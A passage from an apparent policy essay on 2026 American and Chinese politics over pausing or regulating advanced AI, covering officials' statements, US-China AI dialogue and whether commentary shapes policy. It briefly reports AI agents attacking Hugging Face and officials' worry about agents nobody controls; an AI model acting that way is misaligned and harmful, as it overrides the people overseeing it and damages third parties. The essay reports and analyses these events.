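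The arithmetic is roughly right for a complete shutdown, but Amodei had proposed that training continue. By Cruz's own figure, America could lose three months and still be ahead. Cruz also said that the Chinese were putting no safety limits on AI, although Chinese law already required companies to register and test models.

Two weeks later Trump said America's lead over China was "at least a year, maybe a year and a half", as reported in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He meant this as a reason not to share technology with China, but it is also a reason to think America could slow down for longer than Cruz's six months would allow.

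Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, was less dismissive. He wanted "some guardrails" so that AI "doesn't run away", and proposed one big meeting with the industry's leaders. But when a group of Democrats asked him to delay a recess and pass safeguards, he said that rushing rules into law would lose the race to China. Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House, wanted action at once. AP noted that neither man gave concrete steps for Congress to take, so they disagreed more about urgency than about what a law should contain.

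Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, made an extreme version of the race argument. "There is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this," he said on 8 September, according to Bloomberg's *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race*. Bloomberg interpreted the remark as addressed to Americans who object to data centres near their homes. NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'* reports that he ruled out a pause because China wouldn't pause.

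Yet Bessent was also the official negotiating with China about AI safety. International Business Times' *Treasury Secretary Bessent Seeks To Calm AI Concerns* (2026) reports that in early October he criticised "alarmism" but conceded that safe development and more cooperation with China were desirable. These positions are consistent if cooperation covers only accidents and third parties, not the speed of development.

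### Vance and Sacks

Sixteen months earlier, in May 2025, Vance had discussed a pause with the newspaper columnist Ross Douthat, who interviewed him in Rome after the new pope's inaugural Mass. Vance said he had read "AI 2027" but hadn't listened to Douthat's interview with Kokotajlo. He was fairly relaxed about AI's effect on jobs, and pointed out that cash machines had not put bank tellers out of work.

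Douthat asked whether the American government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know. He wondered whether China would pause too, or whether Americans would stop and "find ourselves all enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." He also thought the government was badly placed to offer moral leadership on AI, and hoped Pope Leo would provide it. Homeland Security News Wire's *The AI Race Isn’t Real* quotes the remark about China as a concern about pausing but leaves out that he said he didn't know, which makes him sound more certain than he was.

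In Kokotajlo's scenario, fear of China persuades the government to trust an AI that it shouldn't. Vance had read the scenario and still gave fear of China as the reason a pause might be impossible. He may well have held this view before reading it, but its warning about the arms race didn't lead him to propose a way out.

On 14 September 2026, Vance told reporters that he felt "a little bit weird" about AI companies begging for regulation, and that it seemed like "a bit of a Trojan horse". He didn't say what the companies hoped to gain, according to IANS's *Vance questions AI firms’ push for regulation*. He did want rules that Congress and the White House could agree on, provided America stayed ahead of China.

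Vance explained the suspicion that day in an interview with the New York Post, which *Vance pune capăt nebuniei cu „AI care va distruge omenirea* (Arvinte, 2026) summarises in Romanian. He said he would oppose any rules that shielded AI companies from competition law or encouraged them to behave like a cartel. He saw no evidence that AI would destroy human life, and worried much more about surveillance and inequality. His best point is about competition law, because Amodei's plan does involve coordination between rivals. But the government could address this by setting the limits itself, so that the companies would not need to agree on them.

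Later that week Vance compared the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI to Victor Frankenstein. "If you're building Frankenstein, stop," he said. Salon's *Vance's "Frankenstein" AI defense is a blueprint for 2028* (2026) describes his remarks as no different in substance from Trump's. Sacks had already told the companies, in a post that AP quotes, that the simplest course was to "agree not to build it."

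This advice conflicts with the race argument. If every American laboratory took it, Chinese laboratories would gain as much ground as if Congress had ordered the Americans to stop. Vance and Sacks could reply that they were only calling a bluff. Sacks's wording also describes an agreement among competitors not to build a product, which is close to the cartel he and Vance were warning about.

Sacks accused Amodei of "regulatory capture" in September, and Axios reported in December that Sacks had said the same about the legislation Amodei outlined in November. By then Anthropic had delayed training its next model, a small part of what Sacks had told it to do. Amodei's proposed legislation would let the government block risky training and make a company wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

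That wait would mostly restrict Anthropic, OpenAI and other frontier companies while those behind them caught up, so it would be a poor way to protect their lead. Sacks's charge fits the mandatory assessments and audits better, since small companies can least afford them. To capture the regulator, the companies would also need influence over an administration that Sacks advises and that forced Anthropic to switch off a model in June.

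### Sanders, Casar, Obama and Ansari

At a meeting in Washington on 15 September, Senator Bernie Sanders demanded a complete ban on superintelligence, an AI treaty between Trump and Xi, and a pause on advanced AI until a new federal regulator had rules in place (Common Dreams, *'End the AI Arms Race,' Casar Says at Pro-Human Assembly*, 2026). He replied to people who thought a treaty impossible that Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev had managed one on nuclear arms. However, inspectors could watch missiles being destroyed, an advantage that AI negotiators won't have.

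His partner in the House, Greg Casar of Texas, compared the arms race to a car heading for a cliff, where winning the race means going over the edge first. Their bill would also create a cabinet-level agency for advanced AI, according to MeriTalk's *Rep. Casar*. Casar didn't want to rely on auditors paid by the companies.

Casar argued that an American pause would slow both countries because Chinese models learn from American ones. ChinaTalk and Hyams had made the same point. It is reasonable, but China could still advance during an American pause, which under the bill could begin without a treaty. Casar also thought American restraint would show Beijing that Washington was serious. Beijing might not be convinced, since Chinese state media had been suspicious of the motives behind earlier American limits.

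MeriTalk describes the banned technology as AI that humans cannot control. To enforce the ban, a regulator would have to judge before training began whether people would be able to control the result. Researchers don't yet know how to do this. A limit on something measurable, such as the computing power used to train a model, would be easier to enforce.

Brett Guthrie, a Republican congressman from Kentucky, ridiculed the idea of limiting America and expecting China to go along. That is a good objection to an unconditional pause, but it doesn't apply to a treaty that binds both countries.

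Both parties were more divided than these exchanges suggest. The organisers of the Washington meeting had scheduled the Republican senator Marsha Blackburn and Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon to speak. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, had warned that if America fell behind China on AI, it would "fall behind everywhere".

At an event with Jeffries in the week before Trump's golf-course remarks, Barack Obama said that Democrats should campaign on AI with a plan for safety, a plan to protect children and concrete answers about lost jobs. He did not offer a plan himself, and the remarks that AP quotes do not mention extinction or China.

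On 22 November, Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona shared Alexandr Wang's warning about superintelligence. She wanted Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, and said it "can't wait until 2027", according to Common Dreams. The same day, Sanders addressed his demands to the new Democratic majority, which would not take its seats until January. Ansari was therefore in effect asking a Republican House to pass what its Speaker had declined to hurry in September.

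### How Trump's language changed

Trump made light of the danger when an interviewer raised it on 10 September. According to El Destape, he said that the government would sound the alarm and would always have something to stop a robot it didn't like. Four days later he spoke of a "hoax" and a "sick conspiracy". Before Xi's visit to Washington he wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is", according to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026), and afterwards he said that America was "not going to be putting on brakes".

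Trump had also begun calling the technology "super intelligence", or SI, because he thought "artificial" made it sound fake. His later statements are easy to misread because Sanders uses nearly the same word for a machine beyond human control, while Trump's officials use it for all AI, including chatbots. A promise from Trump to regulate SI would therefore be about AI in general, not specifically the machines Sanders wants to ban.

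In Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump called the technology "almost completely good" but said that it had "some bad elements" and that "we have to be careful". VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes these remarks, in which he also opposed "any form of globalist regulation". Frudd (2026) reports in *Bessent* that Trump then told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted moderate safety rules, but not if these would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". At the White House on 20 November he went a little further, saying "Problem is, it may be too super" and announcing that he and Xi would set up joint guardrails.

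Within ten weeks, Trump had stopped calling the danger a hoax and had accepted that AI might need some limit besides himself. The change is smaller than the most striking quotations suggest, because he had already said "We can put guardrails" on 13 September, without giving details. He also still made the race argument, telling reporters "Whoever wins SI wins" at the press conference where he announced the guardrails.

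A politician can consistently oppose "globalist" rules and accept guardrails with Xi, because a deal between two governments leaves out the United Nations. China wants the UN to be the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

### What Trump and Xi agreed

After the May meeting in Beijing, the two governments gave different accounts. According to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), China's Foreign Ministry said that the leaders had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI. In AFP's *China, US should work together to promote AI development, governance*, Bessent spoke of a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state actors such as criminals and terrorists. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the meeting covers 200 Boeing aircraft, beef plants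 and poultry, but doesn't mention AI.

A White House fact sheet on the September meeting in Washington, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits and a channel for incidents. The White House promised the next exchange by November. China's own statement confirmed the dialogue and the channel. According to Reporter.gr, Bessent had prepared for the meeting in twelve hours of talks with the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng. Both that article and Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* report that Bessent wanted the two sides to discuss AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state actors.

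InfoCom, a Greek technology site, pointed out that the White House had not said when the channel would start, which incidents would justify using it, or what each side would have to disclose. The channel's usefulness depends on these details. If the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face had broken into a Chinese hospital instead, it is unclear from the announcement whether American officials would have called Beijing within the hour, only after OpenAI had finished investigating, or not at all because they judged the break-in minor.

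Most of the results of the November meeting in Shenzhen were stated aloud rather than in writing. Bessent said that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", and later in the same interview that AI should not act alone in "major military actions". These commitments differ, since a naval gun that fires automatically at an incoming missile would break the first but perhaps not the second. VOA found no written statement that included the agreement.

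By contrast, when Joe Biden and Xi agreed in 2024 that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons, the White House included the agreement in its published account of the meeting. The 2026 understanding covers far more weapons but binds the two countries less. Washington was also moving towards more autonomous weapons. In September Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command. He had earlier said that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Senator Mark Kelly had introduced two bills in June to preserve human judgement in war, but Congress hadn't passed them.

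KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that Trump gave no details of what the joint guardrails would be or when the United States and China would negotiate them. Chips remained a separate issue, and The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* notes that the Commerce Department had tightened its limits on China three days before the Shenzhen meeting.

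Commentators had asked for much more. In August, The Standard's *Algorithmic brinkmanship* called for formal protocols between the US and China on AI cyber operations and model safety. In September, Watching America, a site that republishes foreign commentary about America, ran an opinion piece titled *The World Needs AI Guardrails. Trump and Xi Must Now Deliver Them* (2026).

| What writers asked for | Who asked | What the two governments had done by the end of November 2026 |
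|---|---|---|
| Talks on the risks of advanced AI | Sheehan; Center for American Progress | Agreed to them in writing |
| Joint early warning of AI-driven attacks | The Standard, September | Agreed in writing to a channel for incidents, without rules for its use |
| Formal protocols on cyber operations and model safety | The Standard, August | Published none |
| Shared guardrails | Friedman; Watching America | Trump announced some, without details |
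| Binding limits on models that improve themselves | The Standard, September | Agreed to none |
| A slowdown | Friedman | Trump refused |

The governments granted the least demanding requests, which were also the ones that specialists such as Sheehan had thought realistic. Officials may have listened to the specialists. It is equally possible that the specialists, several of whom have worked in government or talk to people who do, were good at guessing what officials would accept.

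### Whether columns change policy

A politician and a columnist who use the same words may have picked them up from the same place. Friedman asked for guardrails in September and Trump announced some in November, but CBS News reports that Trump had already discussed "guardrails" with Xi in May. Columnists took some of the race argument from politicians. Leavy took the phrase "whoever wins AI wins" from Trump, and Thiessen's column appeared four days after Trump said it.

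The closest match between a commentator and a politician is between Friedman and Treasury Secretary Bessent. In May 2026 both warned about small groups getting hold of powerful models, and both wanted Washington and Beijing to act. But AFP reported that analysts had named cybersecurity and AI-designed bioweapons as shared worries before the summit, so Bessent could have reached his view without reading Friedman's column.

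Quotation is better evidence because it at least shows that a politician knew of a text. Vance named "AI 2027", Sanders cited Hinton, Ansari shared Wang's essay, and Jeffries and Casar both cited the companies' chief executives. Hardly any of them cited a newspaper columnist. An insider's admission is more useful in a political fight because opponents can't easily say that the speaker knows nothing about AI. Amodei's essay had the most visible effect of any of these texts, and it changed what politicians had to talk about. Within a day reporters were putting it to Trump, who still said no, and a White House adviser was expecting meetings on what to do next.

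Showing that a piece of writing changed a decision requires an official's testimony, a draft that changed after publication, or timing that rules out other causes. The timing here mostly suggests that the columns did not influence the decision to hold talks. China announced the AI dialogue in May, and Bloomberg's article on Bessent's 8 September remarks mentions a Reuters report that the two governments were already preparing talks for mid-September. Those plans therefore came before Amodei's essay and Friedman's September column.

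The agenda changed between May and September. Bessent at first spoke mainly of keeping models from non-state actors, but by September he was also talking about agents that nobody controls. The July attack on Hugging Face is the simplest explanation, though the essays that followed may have helped keep it in officials' minds.

The influence of an official report is sometimes easier to trace than that of a newspaper column. A commentary in Common Dreams (2026) notes that a congressional commission recommended a "Manhattan Project" for artificial general intelligence (AGI) in late 2024, and that a year later an executive order by Trump compared its task to the Manhattan Project. The resemblance is partly in the wording, because the order was about using AI for scientific research, not building AGI.

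Several other things could explain what the administration did.

Incidents fit the timing of these responses well. Mythos came before the May talks, and the Hugging Face attack came before the September talks. KJZZ reports that in November Trump was under pressure from a string of technology outages, which led him to replace the White House's cyber director. The Associated Press reports that the government and the companies had found no evidence that a cyberattack caused those outages, but an outage can frighten people before anyone knows its cause. But incidents can't be the whole explanation, because Trump used the word "hoax" two months after AI agents had attacked a real company.

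Company lobbying helped popularize the idea of an AI race with China in Washington, but in September the companies wanted different things. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI asked for oversight and didn't get it. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, who thought the risks were overblown, was on the phone with Trump when the president dismissed those risks. Trump took Huang's side, but this doesn't show that Huang persuaded him.

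Officials also have briefings that outsiders can't read. On the day Bessent said nothing else would matter if China pulled away, the FBI and two other agencies accused Chinese companies of extracting huge amounts of data from American models. He presumably knew more about this than any columnist did. That knowledge may be the best explanation for his alarm, but outsiders can't test it.

Trump's own statements come closest to the explanation that he fears for the markets. Shares slipped on the morning of 14 September at the prospect of a slower build-out, and he posted "Don't kill the Golden Goose!" In November he again supported rules only on the condition that they not destroy trillions of dollars. This fear explains well why he opposes strict regulation, but not why he softened.

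Pressure from voters might explain why Trump softened his position on AI. Common Dreams' *The 'AI Race' Against China Is a Dangerous, Dishonest Narrative* cites a poll in which three in four Americans thought that AI companies were doing too little to prevent serious harm, and another in which 71 percent opposed data centres in their area. But if Trump had been chasing votes, he would have done better to soften before the midterm elections than after them. He may have been preparing for a Democratic Congress. Or he may have wanted something to announce after a trip that had produced few concrete results, and a promise of guardrails without details committed him to nothing specific.

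Columns may still influence politicians more slowly, by persuading some voters or by making a position respectable enough for an official to hold in public. Some guest essayists can also reach officials without the newspaper. Eric Schmidt, for instance, advised Washington directly when he led the national security commission on AI. When someone like that publishes an essay and the government later does what it recommends, officials may have heard the advice from the essayist directly.
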